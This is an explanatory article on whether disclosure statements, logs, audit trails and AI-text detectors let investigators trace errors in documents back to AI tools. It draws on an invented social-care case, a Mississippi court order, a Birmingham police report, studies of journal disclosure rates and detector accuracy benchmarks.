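# Whether disclosure and logging of AI use make later errors traceable to the AI

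## What it means to trace an error to an AI output

Tracing an error to an AI output means working out, after a document or decision turns out to be wrong, whether an AI system produced the wrong part, whether that part led to the harm that followed, and who is responsible. This is needed because people now use generative AI (systems that write text or code on request) to draft medical notes, court orders, case files and software, then edit the drafts and put their own names to them. Lawmakers and engineers have proposed two main aids, disclosure and logging. Disclosure is a statement to readers or affected people that someone used AI on the work. Logging is the automatic recording of what a system received, did and produced.

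In an invented but ordinary case, a clerk in a council's social care department runs the recording of a home visit through an AI tool in March, and the tool drafts a summary. The draft includes a statement that the client's daughter comes in every day to cook. Nobody said this during the visit, and the client has no daughter. The clerk corrects two names, cuts a paragraph, misses the sentence about the daughter and pastes the result into the case file. In October a panel reviews the client's care, reads that her family provides her meals, and ends her home help. In November she goes into hospital malnourished.

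Social Work Today reports a social worker's account of an AI tool that put suicidal ideation into a summary, although the client had never mentioned it. Councils are adopting such tools quickly, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found the current approach to evaluating them "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

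### Four questions

Anyone investigating the client's missing meals has four separate things to find out.

- Involvement: did anyone use AI on this summary at all?
- Authorship: which parts of the summary came from the tool and which from the clerk? In particular, where did the daughter come from?
- Causation: would the client have lost her home help, and gone hungry, without that sentence?
- Responsibility: which person or organisation must answer for it?

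Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the next. Even if the council confirms that the clerk used the tool, the mention of the daughter may have come from the clerk, who had another client's file open. If the tool did write the sentence, the panel may still have been cutting everyone's home help that autumn to save money. And even if the panel cut the help because of that sentence, the clerk, the social worker who made the visit, the council and the company that sold the tool can each blame the others.

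Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, put the causation question as a subtraction. A party's causal contribution to a harm is

$$\kappa = \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{what happened}] - \Pr[\text{harm} \mid \text{the same events without that party's part}]$$

Suppose the client had a 90% chance of losing her home help with the sentence in her file and a 60% chance without it. The tool's contribution is then 0.3. Nobody can observe the 60%, because the sentence was in the file. Hu and colleagues accept that $\kappa$ is a theoretical reference point that investigators can only approximate, for instance by replay (running the recorded case again with one thing changed). They also distinguish responsibility from causation, and they hold that a party is responsible for a harm only if it contributed to the harm and could reasonably have foreseen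 it. Any remaining responsibility falls to institutions, such as standards bodies and regulators, that could have closed the gap and did not.

Confirming that an AI tool helped draft a document does not establish which errors came from the tool. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi issued an error-ridden order pausing a state law on diversity programs in schools. In a letter that October, the judge, Wingate (2025), confirmed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to help draft the order. He did not identify which passages or errors came from Perplexity. He attributed the root cause to "a lapse in human oversight", since an early draft had gone onto the public docket without the usual review, and wrote that checking the cases cited in his orders was his own job.

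In the other case, a safety advisory group in Birmingham, the local body that advises on large events, recommended in October 2025 that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv get no tickets for a football match there. A police report to the group cited an earlier match against West Ham United that never took place. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, recounts that the chief constable denied any use of AI on the report, while another interviewee told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot. Gizmodo reported that the chief constable admitted the use of AI after weeks of denying it. It was therefore a witness rather than a record that answered whether AI was involved and whether it had produced the error.

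Causation is much harder to establish here. The invented fixture is one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists in the police report, and several of the others exaggerate what Dutch police had said about disorder in Amsterdam. The police wrote the report for a meeting on 24 October, eight days after the group had given its advice on tickets. That timing does not rule out an effect from Copilot's error, because the group meant to reconsider the matter afresh based on the report, and Cooke thinks the inaccuracies were already in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation. Still, Cooke's main explanation is confirmation bias among the officers, and the evidence for it is far stronger than any evidence that the invented fixture changed the outcome. Establishing responsibility took even longer. The Home Affairs Committee's *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct* (2026),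 from late August, concerns that watchdog's investigation of officers, staff and the former chief constable.

### What each kind of record can answer

Two organisations usually hold the records. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the definitions in the EU's AI Act, distinguishes between the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for non-private purposes. In the social care case, the software company is the provider and the council is the deployer.

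Disclosure is usually a label or declaration on the finished work. A line at the foot of the summary, "prepared with AI assistance", would show only that AI was involved, not whether it produced the false sentence, because the line applies to the whole summary. Edited work may also lawfully go without a label. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the EU's duty to label AI text on matters of public interest does not apply if a knowledgeable person has properly reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility.

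A first draft is the text as the AI produced it, before any person edited it. It is the best evidence of authorship, because if the daughter is in the first draft, the clerk did not invent her. California's law on AI-assisted police reports, according to the text in the legislation database AGORA, requires agencies to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report. But a first draft doesn't show why the tool produced the sentence or how the panel later interpreted it.

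A log is an automatic record of what a system received, did and produced, with times and identifiers. The council's tool might log the audio, the software version, the instructions that shaped the summary and the output. An investigator could use these to settle authorship and begin to examine causation, for example by checking whether the tool misheard a sentence about a neighbour's daughter. Asking the tool again later is a poor substitute. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft tried to reproduce the error that the Birmingham police had reported and could not. A tool's log normally ends when the text leaves the tool, so it would not cover the panel's meeting in October.

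An audit trail is a set of logs and records of human decisions, complete and protected enough for an outsider to reconstruct what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events (model versions, data, settings) to approvals, waivers and named owners. Such a record would show the council who approved the tool for home visits and on what tests, who accepted the summary, and what material the panel had. It can support a conclusion about what caused the error. It can also supply facts relevant to responsibility, such as who signed and who had received a warning, but whether the council owes the client anything remains a question of law and judgement.

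### Why blended work is hard to trace

The clerk's paste in March probably damaged the trace the most. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Only the Final Text Survives* that copying text from an AI system into a report or an email breaks its link to the log, and nobody can restore that link from the words alone. They propose building a signal into the wording itself, as a watermark does (a statistical pattern in generated text that someone with the key can detect later). Companies can have commercial reasons to avoid watermarks. For *Exploring Industry Practices and Perspectives on AI Attribution in Co-Creative Use Cases*, He and Do interviewed 12 people who work on generative AI products at one multinational company. The manager of a chatbot explained that users would have the extra step of removing a watermark whenever they reused the text, so the team had added a function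 for copying without one.

Edits also make errors harder to trace. A colleague on a course-writing tool told He and Do that users can change anything in the text, so there is no good way to track who wrote what. In a data-entry tool at the same company, a coloured tag marks what the AI filled in, but the tag disappears once a person edits the entry, even to correct a comma. Under that design, the clerk's correction of two names could have removed the tag from the whole summary and made it look like human work. Better tracking would not remove all of the difficulty, because some of it is conceptual. One interviewee described working out the ideas alone and having the AI put them into words, so the AI wrote all of the text but did none of the thinking. This distinction hardly matters for a false fact like the daughter, since somebody or something introduced it. It could matter a great deal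 for a bad recommendation that the clerk had partly formed and the tool phrased persuasively.

An error in AI text can go unnoticed for months. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that combine people and AI, argues that AI text receives less scrutiny because it looks polished, although checking it takes the expertise that organisations hoped to save. *HAIF* doesn't measure this effect, but the explanation fits the case here. Nothing about a daughter who cooks looks wrong, so the sentence stays in the file until something else goes wrong. In both of Ojewale and colleagues' scenarios, one at a bank and one in a health system, harm surfaces months after the tool went into use.

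By then the log may no longer exist. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. If the council's tool counts as high-risk and the council keeps logs for only the minimum period, it will delete the March log in September, a month before the panel meets. If the log is on the provider's servers and the council has no control over it, the council has no duty to keep it.

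Human records can be just as fragile. Cooke could not establish what Dutch officers had told the Birmingham force at a decisive online meeting, and a perfect Copilot log would not have shown it. Nobody recorded the meeting, accounts of it differ, and the officer who attended typed up handwritten notes as an email and threw the originals away.

### What complainants, litigants and monitors need

People come to a trace with different purposes, and a record that satisfies one of them may be useless to another.

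To trace an error to an AI output, a complainant must first know that AI was used, although correcting the error often doesn't require that knowledge. In Mississippi the defendants asked the court to correct the order, and Wingate replaced it three days after issuing it, about three months before acknowledging the AI. The defendants got no explanation. Wingate called the mistakes "clerical" and turned down a request to put the original back on the public docket, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Judge in Mississippi Admits Staff Used AI to Draft Inaccurate Order* (2025). The admission followed questions from Senator Charles Grassley, who asked directly whether the judge or any staff had used generative AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The client in the care case could likewise get her file corrected by proving that she has no daughter, but knowing about the tool gives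 her grounds to ask for the first draft and the log while they still exist, and to ask which other clients' files the tool was used on. Article 26 of the AI Act will give some people this knowledge, since deployers must tell a person when certain high-risk systems make, or help to make, decisions about them.

A litigant needs evidence about one summary from one day in March. Ojewale and colleagues describe a comparable dispute, in which a bank customer follows a chatbot's advice on a mortgage and later learns that the product was unsuitable. The bank's reviewers have to find out which version of the model was answering customers at the time, what instructions and settings it had, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations this information is scattered across tracking software, configuration files and email threads. General statistics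 cannot replace it. If a tool invents a fact in one summary out of a hundred, it is a plausible source of the error, but that rate does not establish that the tool, rather than the clerk, invented the daughter in this summary.

A monitor, meaning a regulator, a hospital safety office or a researcher who watches for patterns, has nearly the opposite priorities. In the health scenario of Ojewale and colleagues, a safety office notices a cluster of delayed follow-ups after abnormal test results, many of them in patients whose doctors used an AI tool to draft the visit note. The office needs to know which version was active at each visit and how often doctors accepted the draft almost unchanged. It can manage without proof in any single case, but it needs comparable records for many cases, including visits that went well and visits where nobody used the tool, to calculate how often follow-ups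 are delayed with and without it.

Public monitors often have much less evidence to work with. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that collects AI incidents from public sources, lists the Birmingham affair under the heading *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026). According to its AI-generated summary, the police used Copilot to draft the report, and the false information led to the ban. Cooke's letter, from seven weeks earlier, describes a search rather than drafting, and places the advice against the fans before the report. The entry is right that AI was involved, but it overstates AI's role in writing the report and causing the ban. That is tolerable in a list of incidents involving AI, but a serious flaw in any count of harms that AI caused.

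### How much depends on the records

Hu and colleagues make the strongest claim, that explicit provenance (a record of which component and which party contributed what) is "the necessary condition" for responsible use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Without that record, they argue, each party blames another. Nian and colleagues agree at least that nobody can settle responsibility before knowing which agent produced which part. The Mississippi order is a counterexample to the general claim, because the court corrected the error and the judge answered for it without any public record of which words came from Perplexity.

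Others think records help but leave the main dispute unresolved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a trace can be complete enough for debugging but not for accountability. For example, a tool's history may show that a message was sent, but not who authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. The person whose account or transaction changed often has no equivalent record.

A third position assigns responsibility without requiring anyone to trace the error, as some legal rules also do. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), which deals with software under nuclear quality-assurance rules, treats the person directing the work as its author and as responsible for it, however much of it the AI produced. The developers still keep session logs so that others can reconstruct the history of the code, and they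 found that AI-written summaries of those logs obscured what the agent had decided. In the care case, this principle would let the client hold somebody to account without anyone opening a log, but the council would have no way of knowing whether the tool had put invented relatives into other people's files.

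## Learning that AI was used: what disclosure rules deliver

In both the Mississippi and Birmingham cases, the use of AI came to light because somebody asked. A disclosure rule should make such questions unnecessary if writers follow it. Scientific publishing is a good place to check whether they do, because most leading journals have such a rule and researchers have searched many thousands of papers for disclosure statements.

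### Many rules, few statements

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 journals from the top quarter of a standard citation ranking. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy on it. He and Bu then obtained 164,579 full papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023. They used a keyword search to find possible disclosures and a language model to discard those about AI used in the research rather than the writing. This left 76 papers with disclosures, about 0.1% of those published since 2023.

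To estimate actual AI use, He and Bu treated each group of abstracts as a mixture of human and AI text and found the proportions that best explained how often each adjective appeared. This method estimates AI use across a group but cannot identify individual papers that used it. Estimated use grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. In the first quarter of 2025, it was roughly 40 times the disclosure rate, which had risen slowly to 0.43%.

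The ratio of 40 to 1 should not be read as a rate of rule-breaking, because He and Bu's method cannot distinguish a polished sentence from a generated section, and many publishers exempt copy-editing from disclosure, as Gray (2025) notes in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*. The parallel growth is also a weak test of the policies. Nearly all of them allow AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use. A better test would be to compare how often authors disclose with and without a policy. About two-thirds of the 76 disclosing papers came from journals with a policy, and about 70% of the journals have one, which suggests that the policies made little difference to disclosure. But 76 papers is a small sample, and He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy.

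For someone tracing an error, the practical issue is how much to infer from a missing statement. Suppose a share $u$ of papers involve AI, a share $d$ disclose it, and nobody declares AI use falsely. Then

$$\Pr[\text{AI used} \mid \text{no disclosure}] = \frac{u-d}{1-d}$$

If He and Bu's figures are correct, $d$ is 0.43% and $u$ is forty times that, or 17.2%. The formula gives 16.8%, so finding no disclosure on a paper lowers the chance that AI was involved by less than half a percentage point.

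The disclosure rate depends a lot on which publishers' papers are in the sample. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, drew 12,866 full texts from engineering journals, including subscription articles, and found disclosures in 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. Of the 98 disclosing articles in 2025, 79 came from the publisher Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration on generative AI. Without Elsevier, the 2025 rate is 1.3%. Cokyasar suspects that He and Bu's sample, mostly open-access copies, lacked many Elsevier papers. He and Bu's rate must also be lower partly because their count starts in 2023, when almost nobody disclosed.

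### Where authors do disclose

Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) examined two large conferences, ICLR (machine learning) and EMNLP (language processing). They found disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to one and 40% of those accepted at the other. Even the lower rate is 400 times the rate He and Bu found.

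One explanation is that the conferences gave authors a place to put the statement. ICLR encouraged a separate section in the paper, and EMNLP let authors use either the main text or a submission checklist. Elsevier's share of the engineering disclosures is consistent with this. But medical journals have also asked authors directly. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues (*Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*) counted answers to a required question at the JAMA Network journals, and AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*) did the same for BMJ Group journals after disclosure became mandatory there.

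| Papers | How authors learn that they should disclose | Number examined | Share disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields, since 2023 (He and Bu) | Usually a written policy | 75,172 published | 0.1% |
| 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Required question | 82,829 submitted | 2.7% |
| 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Mandatory disclosure at submission | 25,114 submitted | 5.7% |
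| EMNLP 2025 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Main text or checklist | 3,216 accepted | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Separate section encouraged | 19,525 submitted | 64% |

A required question probably helps, but it cannot account for most of the gap. The conference papers are more recent, and the JAMA Network rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over the period. Computer scientists also seem more comfortable using AI and admitting it. None of these counts compares different forms within the same field and year, so how much the form contributes is a guess.

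Disclosure rates in medicine can understate how many authors use AI. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports that a detection tool found AI text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024 to the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. The publisher required disclosure at submission, yet fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Price (2025), *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites similarly low compliance at a British business school, where 74% of students left the mandatory AI declaration on their coursework coversheet blank.

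Even an honest disclosure may not reach the reader. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use on 4.1% of the manuscripts they counted at *JAMA Network Open*. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 15 of 7,251 articles published in the same journal (0.2%) disclosed AI help with the writing in their acknowledgements. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the second study starts in January 2022, before ChatGPT, and excludes uses such as coding. Still, some declarations may have stayed in the submission system, and He and Bu found a few journals that ask for disclosure only there or in the cover letter. An investigator who finds no disclosure in the published paper should ask the journal for the submission form.

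Commercial software can also lose this information at publication. He and Do learned about one data tool that marks AI entries, but its designers left the marks out of the published table to avoid clutter.

### What the statements are worth to an investigator

Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions that did not have authors in common. In it, the submitters say that a language model polished the writing and had no part in the ideas, methods or data analysis, and they take full responsibility for the content. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged the statement as AI-generated.

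This statement discloses that AI was involved, and an author who has accepted responsibility in writing will find it hard to blame the tool later. But it is almost useless for establishing authorship. An investigator would most want to rely on the sentence that rules out any AI role in the analysis, yet 95 sets of authors adopted it without changing a word to fit their own work. It may be true of many of them. If a reference in one of these papers turns out to be invented, the statement doesn't help determine whether the model produced it while "polishing" or an author copied it from somewhere else.

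Most disclosures are shorter and vaguer. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, found 51 statements in 2,046 research articles from the first half of 2025. The statements averaged 43 words and typically said that a tool had "improved" or "enhanced" the text, without saying what had changed. In about a quarter, the authors accepted responsibility. In a handful, they declared that they had used no AI.

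Authors mostly disclose using AI for the tasks least likely to introduce a factual error. Among ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mention editing the paper and 2.1% mention generating synthetic data. Those shares could reflect how people use the tools, but Gray finds that disclosures don't match anonymous surveys. In one survey from early 2024, 13% of researchers said they used AI to proofread drafts and 12.5% to write first drafts. Among papers with a disclosure, about 80% reported proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% reported generating text. The sample of disclosures was small, but the gap is large enough to suggest that authors disclose light uses of AI and leave out heavy ones. If so, an investigator shouldn't assume from a truthful disclosure of editing that AI did nothing else.

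Mirończuk (2026) points out in *When disclosure rules are not enough* that an account of where a model was used doesn't establish whether the author understood the resulting claims and could defend them. This limit applies even to complete and honest disclosures. A researcher who reads each source a model suggests could truthfully write the same disclosure as one who accepts the list without reading the sources.

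### Why people keep quiet

In surveys, researchers admit to using AI without disclosing it. Gray reports that in a 2025 Springer Nature survey, about half of all AI use had gone undisclosed, as had more than three-quarters of use among PhD students and early-career researchers. In a *Nature* survey cited by Ans and colleagues, 17% of mid-career researchers said they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it, and another 47% said they had not done so but would be willing to.

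Part of the problem is confusion about what must be disclosed. Of the 65 leading computer science conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked, 35 had a disclosure policy, and most of those borrowed theirs from a professional society. Two of the four main societies ask authors to disclose any use of AI but give little guidance on when or where, and none of the four specifies what details to include. When 109 researchers rated how necessary disclosure is on a scale from 1 to 5, generating synthetic data averaged 4.02, writing or editing code 2.96, and finding relevant literature 2.46, but individual ratings varied widely. Glynn, whom Bradford quotes in *The Scientist*, thinks publishers should stop exempting "light editing", since nobody can say where it ends. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* warns that an author may also fail to recognise that AI contributed at all, a problem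 that rewording the rule won't fix.

Others don't disclose their AI use because they expect disclosure to count against them. Mirończuk describes an experiment by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 American laypeople judged a researcher who had delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted that researcher less to run future projects, and expected the work to be less accurate. This shows that openly using AI in research can hurt a researcher's reputation, at least among people outside research. The experiment didn't test whether an author does worse by disclosing than by saying nothing, because no participants judged a researcher who said nothing.

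A more recent experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, summarised by Mohapatra and Pruthi, comes closer to that comparison, and its results are more encouraging. Readers who saw research abstracts with no disclosure speculated about the text's origin, while disclosure settled their suspicions and increased trust. But readers gave the highest clarity ratings to abstracts labelled as written by people and edited by AI, and the lowest quality and trust ratings to those labelled as written entirely by AI. Authors who expect these reactions will disclose editing more readily than drafting, which is roughly the pattern in the published statements.

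Mohapatra and Pruthi note that disclosing AI translation can also reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, and reviewers may hold that against the paper. They suggest hiding such disclosures from reviewers until the review is over.

Authors who avoid these drawbacks by not disclosing are unlikely to be caught. Journals mostly take authors at their word, and authors can remove signs of AI use. Gray reports that several words the press had publicised as signs of AI writing, including "delve", soon became less common in new papers, while less well-known markers kept becoming more common. Some authors may have dropped the publicised words only to improve their style, but others were presumably hiding their use of AI.

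### The threat of a penalty

A disclosure rule can still be useful after an error has come out, because it makes failing to disclose AI use a breach in itself. If the form included a direct question about AI, the author has also made a false statement that the journal has on file. The journal can act on either without working out whether the AI caused the error. Glynn wants publishers to retract papers more quickly when improper AI use is clear.

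Courts are better placed than journals to carry out this threat. Some, including the Federal Court of Canada, require lawyers to declare AI use in their filings. Opposing lawyers have every reason to look up the cases a filing cites, and if a case doesn't exist, people soon ask who or what invented it. The judge can then penalise the missing declaration as well as the bad citation. Nobody has a comparable motive to check an ordinary journal article, let alone the summary of a home visit.

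The threat of a penalty for not disclosing AI use only works if somebody can prove the use later, from the text or a log. Vague thresholds weaken it further, because an author can say that the tool only did light editing. The penalty may also encourage people to paste in a stock statement to be safe, which could partly explain why 95 submissions carried the same one.

Mohapatra and Pruthi point out that disclosure can also help authors, because disclosing AI use in advance gives them evidence if a detector later flags their work for using more AI than the rules allow.

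### What a useful disclosure would state

Hswen, an editor on the panel described in *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), asked for the tool, its version, the prompts, the dates of use and the role that AI played in the research. Glickman, another editor on the panel, added that editors learn little from a statement that AI was used if it doesn't give the purpose. Aldawsari's *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar complaint about yes-or-no declarations and proposes asking for more detail when the use carries more risk. That seems sensible, since authors are unlikely to fill in a long form for minor corrections. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes a structured form that guides authors through reporting their AI use, so that they don't have to write a statement from scratch.

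Mohapatra and Pruthi offer a template based on what most of their respondents wanted. Authors list the important tasks for which they did and did not use AI, describe how they checked the output (for example, two authors tested the generated code), and accept responsibility. The template leaves out the name of the model because fewer than half of the respondents cared about it. Readers may not need that information, but its absence is a serious problem for tracing an error, because an investigator needs the tool, version and date to know which provider to approach and which log to ask for.

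Naming the person who checked the output is just as useful. Users of one data tool in He and Do's interviews asked to see the last human reviewer's name so they could go to that person when an entry made no sense.

In the social care case, such a disclosure would take two sentences. The first would name the tool and its version and give the date in March when it drafted the summary from a recording. The second would say that the clerk corrected two names and cut a paragraph, and that nobody checked the rest against the recording. A panel member who read the second sentence in October might have phoned the client before ending her home help.

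## Detecting AI use when nobody disclosed it

Without a disclosure, an investigator may have only the finished text to examine. Experienced readers and automatic detectors can look for signs of AI, but it is much easier to detect patterns of AI use across a group of documents than to determine the origin of one. A watermark can work better, but only if the company behind the tool had already built it in when the text was generated.

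### What experienced readers notice

The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues tested whether police supervisors, who spend years reading and approving reports, can spot those written with AI assistance. Their triple-blind experiment used 80 reports from a randomised trial. Officers had drafted 20 of them with Draft One, which the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes as a tool that writes reports from body-camera audio. The 92 reviewers were sergeants or above and had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. They made 354 evaluations without knowing which reports involved AI.

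The reviewers' guesses about AI use were no better than chance. The AUC was 0.50, meaning that in a random pair of one AI-assisted and one conventional report, the AI-assisted one would seem more suspicious only half the time. Yet the reviewers rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy ($p = 0.038$). Adams told the ACLU that the effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. The reviewers approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

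These results are compatible because a difference between two groups can be real but too small to identify individual members. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop from the 50th to the 36th percentile is about 0.36 standard deviations. Given one AI-assisted and one conventional report, an investigator who ignored the reviewers' guesses and always picked the report they rated less accurate would find the AI-assisted one about 60% of the time. A quarter of the reports in the experiment were AI-assisted. If a report was rated one standard deviation below the average for conventional reports, the chance that it was AI-assisted rises from 25% to about 31%. Officers' own reports vary so much in quality that a poor one is only weak evidence of AI use. He and Bu's estimates of AI use in journals also can't show which individual papers used it.

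Even the group difference needs replication. Adams and colleagues tested six ratings, and a $p$ of 0.038 would not be significant after a standard correction for six tests. The conventional reports scored better on all six, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the ratings were independent. They probably weren't, because a reviewer who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on several ratings. The combined quality score showed no difference.

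Computer analysis found that the AI-assisted reports used more complex language and were harder to read, but the supervisors' ratings didn't vary with complexity. Adams and colleagues point out that detecting AI isn't a supervisor's job, and conclude that any policy relying on supervisors to do it needs a substitute.

Recognizing the style of AI writing may not help much in finding factual errors. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test of Draft One on a past case. The tool wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but in the footage the woman said there had been no threats. An officer reviewing the case caught the error. The wording of such a sentence doesn't show that it is false, so a reviewer needs the recording to find the error.

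### Automatic detectors on mixed text

Some automatic detectors measure how predictable a text's words are to a language model, and others learn from labelled examples of human and AI text. Many published tests treat each document as the work of one author, human or machine, but the clerk's summary had two authors.

*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) recorded 99 people writing in an editor that could continue or revise their text on request. The editor stored every prompt and edit, so the researchers knew where each token (a word or part of a word) came from. They kept 362 texts, about three-quarters co-written with AI. On average, AI produced half the tokens, and authorship switched between person and AI 23 times per text. The researchers then ran ten detectors on the texts, counting a text as AI-written if at least half its tokens came from AI.

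The two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, did best. GPTZero wrongly flagged 11.5% of the texts that were less than half AI, and Pangram 15.5%. The accuracy scores Dycke and colleagues report imply that GPTZero missed about 10% of the mostly-AI texts and Pangram about 3%. Seven of the eight open detectors flagged more than 95% of the mostly human texts, which makes their flags worthless at those settings. Some of them could still rank texts fairly well by AI content, so part of the problem is probably where the cut-off was set.

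In calculating false positive rates for the commercial detectors, Dycke and colleagues counted a verdict of "mixed" as a flag, so a text that was 40% AI and correctly labelled as mixed was recorded as an error. The risk of being wrongly flagged may therefore be lower than 11.5% for somebody who used no AI.

The results on single sentences matter more for authorship, and they are worse. GPTZero wrongly flagged 18.1% of human sentences as AI-written, and Pangram 33.5%. If the tool wrote half of the sentences in the client's summary, a flag on the one about her daughter would raise the chance that the tool wrote it from 50% to about 83% with GPTZero, or about 74% with Pangram. That could justify asking the provider for its log, but it is weak evidence for blaming the tool or clearing the clerk.

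Dycke and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell if AI had done more than polish the language, a distinction closer to the one in many disclosure rules. They treated AI sentences as acceptable if the writer had only asked for polishing. Both commercial detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the acceptable sentences. This is unsurprising, since a detector has access only to the wording, not to the writer's request. A detector therefore cannot check the claim researchers make most often in their disclosures, that they used AI only to polish the language.

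Heavier AI editing doesn't reliably make detection easier. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on human documents that language models rewrote in eight rounds, starting with 15% of the sentences and ending with all of them. Fast-DetectGPT, an open detector from 2023, flagged 41.7% of the untouched government reports but only 18.9% of the fully rewritten ones. It also flagged human originals more often than the final AI versions for essays, news articles and scientific abstracts. RADAR, another open detector, flagged only 0.1% of the untouched government reports, but it caught only 0.4% of the fully rewritten ones.

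| Detector and material | Wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, whole co-written texts (Dycke and colleagues) | 11.5% | about 10% |
| Pangram, whole co-written texts (Dycke and colleagues) | 15.5% | about 3% |
| GPTZero, single sentences (Dycke and colleagues) | 18.1% | about 11% |
| Pangram, single sentences (Dycke and colleagues) | 33.5% | about 4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, government reports (Bsharat and colleagues) | 41.7% | 81.1% |
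| RADAR, government reports (Bsharat and colleagues) | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Haiku, sentences in government reports (Bsharat and colleagues) | 3.6% | 69.3% |

The last row shows the results of asking a chatbot model whether AI wrote a sentence. In the last three rows, the misses are for the final versions, in which AI had rewritten every sentence.

Bsharat and colleagues found that versions mixing human and AI sentences were often harder to detect than either extreme, and that sentences AI had shortened were generally harder to detect than ones it had expanded. They also cite a 2025 benchmark by Saha and Feizi in which lightly polished text was difficult to tell from human writing. Some of these misses wouldn't matter to an investigator. Bsharat and colleagues instructed the models to preserve every name, number and fact, so any false statement in the rewritten reports should already have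 been in the originals. A tool that invents a relative adds a new error, and neither test measured whether detectors catch invented facts.

Tuning a detector to catch light AI editing may also make it flag more good human writing as AI-written, a possibility raised by *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text. The benchmark also found that detector performance varied substantially with the subject matter and with how people and AI had worked together, so an error rate measured on student essays may not hold for care records.

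A detector that grades how much AI contributed would be more useful than one that answers yes or no. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) proposes four classes: human text, text lightly rewritten by AI, text heavily rewritten by AI, and text that AI continued from a short opening. If the last label were reliable, an investigator could conclude from it that AI supplied most of the content, but either rewriting label would leave open whether the human or the AI supplied a given fact.

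### What a flag is worth

A detector with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false accusations if AI use is rare. Suppose a council runs a detector on 1,000 visit summaries, and AI wrote most of the text in 10 of them. The detector catches 90% of the AI summaries and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, which is far better than either commercial detector performed on co-written texts. It correctly flags 9 summaries and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of the accusations are false.

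In general, if AI wrote a share $u$ of the documents, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, then

$$\Pr[\text{AI} \mid \text{flag}] = \frac{us}{us + (1-u)f}$$

If the detector had GPTZero's false positive rate of 11.5% instead of 1%, the council would wrongly flag about 114 summaries, and a flagged summary would have a 7% chance of being mostly AI-written. But if AI wrote most of 400 summaries rather than 10, about 84% of the same detector's flags would be correct. The value of a flag therefore depends heavily on how common AI use is, and too little of that use is disclosed to estimate it.

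Investigators start with an error, which gives them an advantage over a council screening its files at random. If a court filing cites a case that doesn't exist, AI use is already fairly likely before anyone runs a detector, and a flag from the detector makes it more likely. An ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, gives investigators no such reason to suspect AI use.

### How a watermark works

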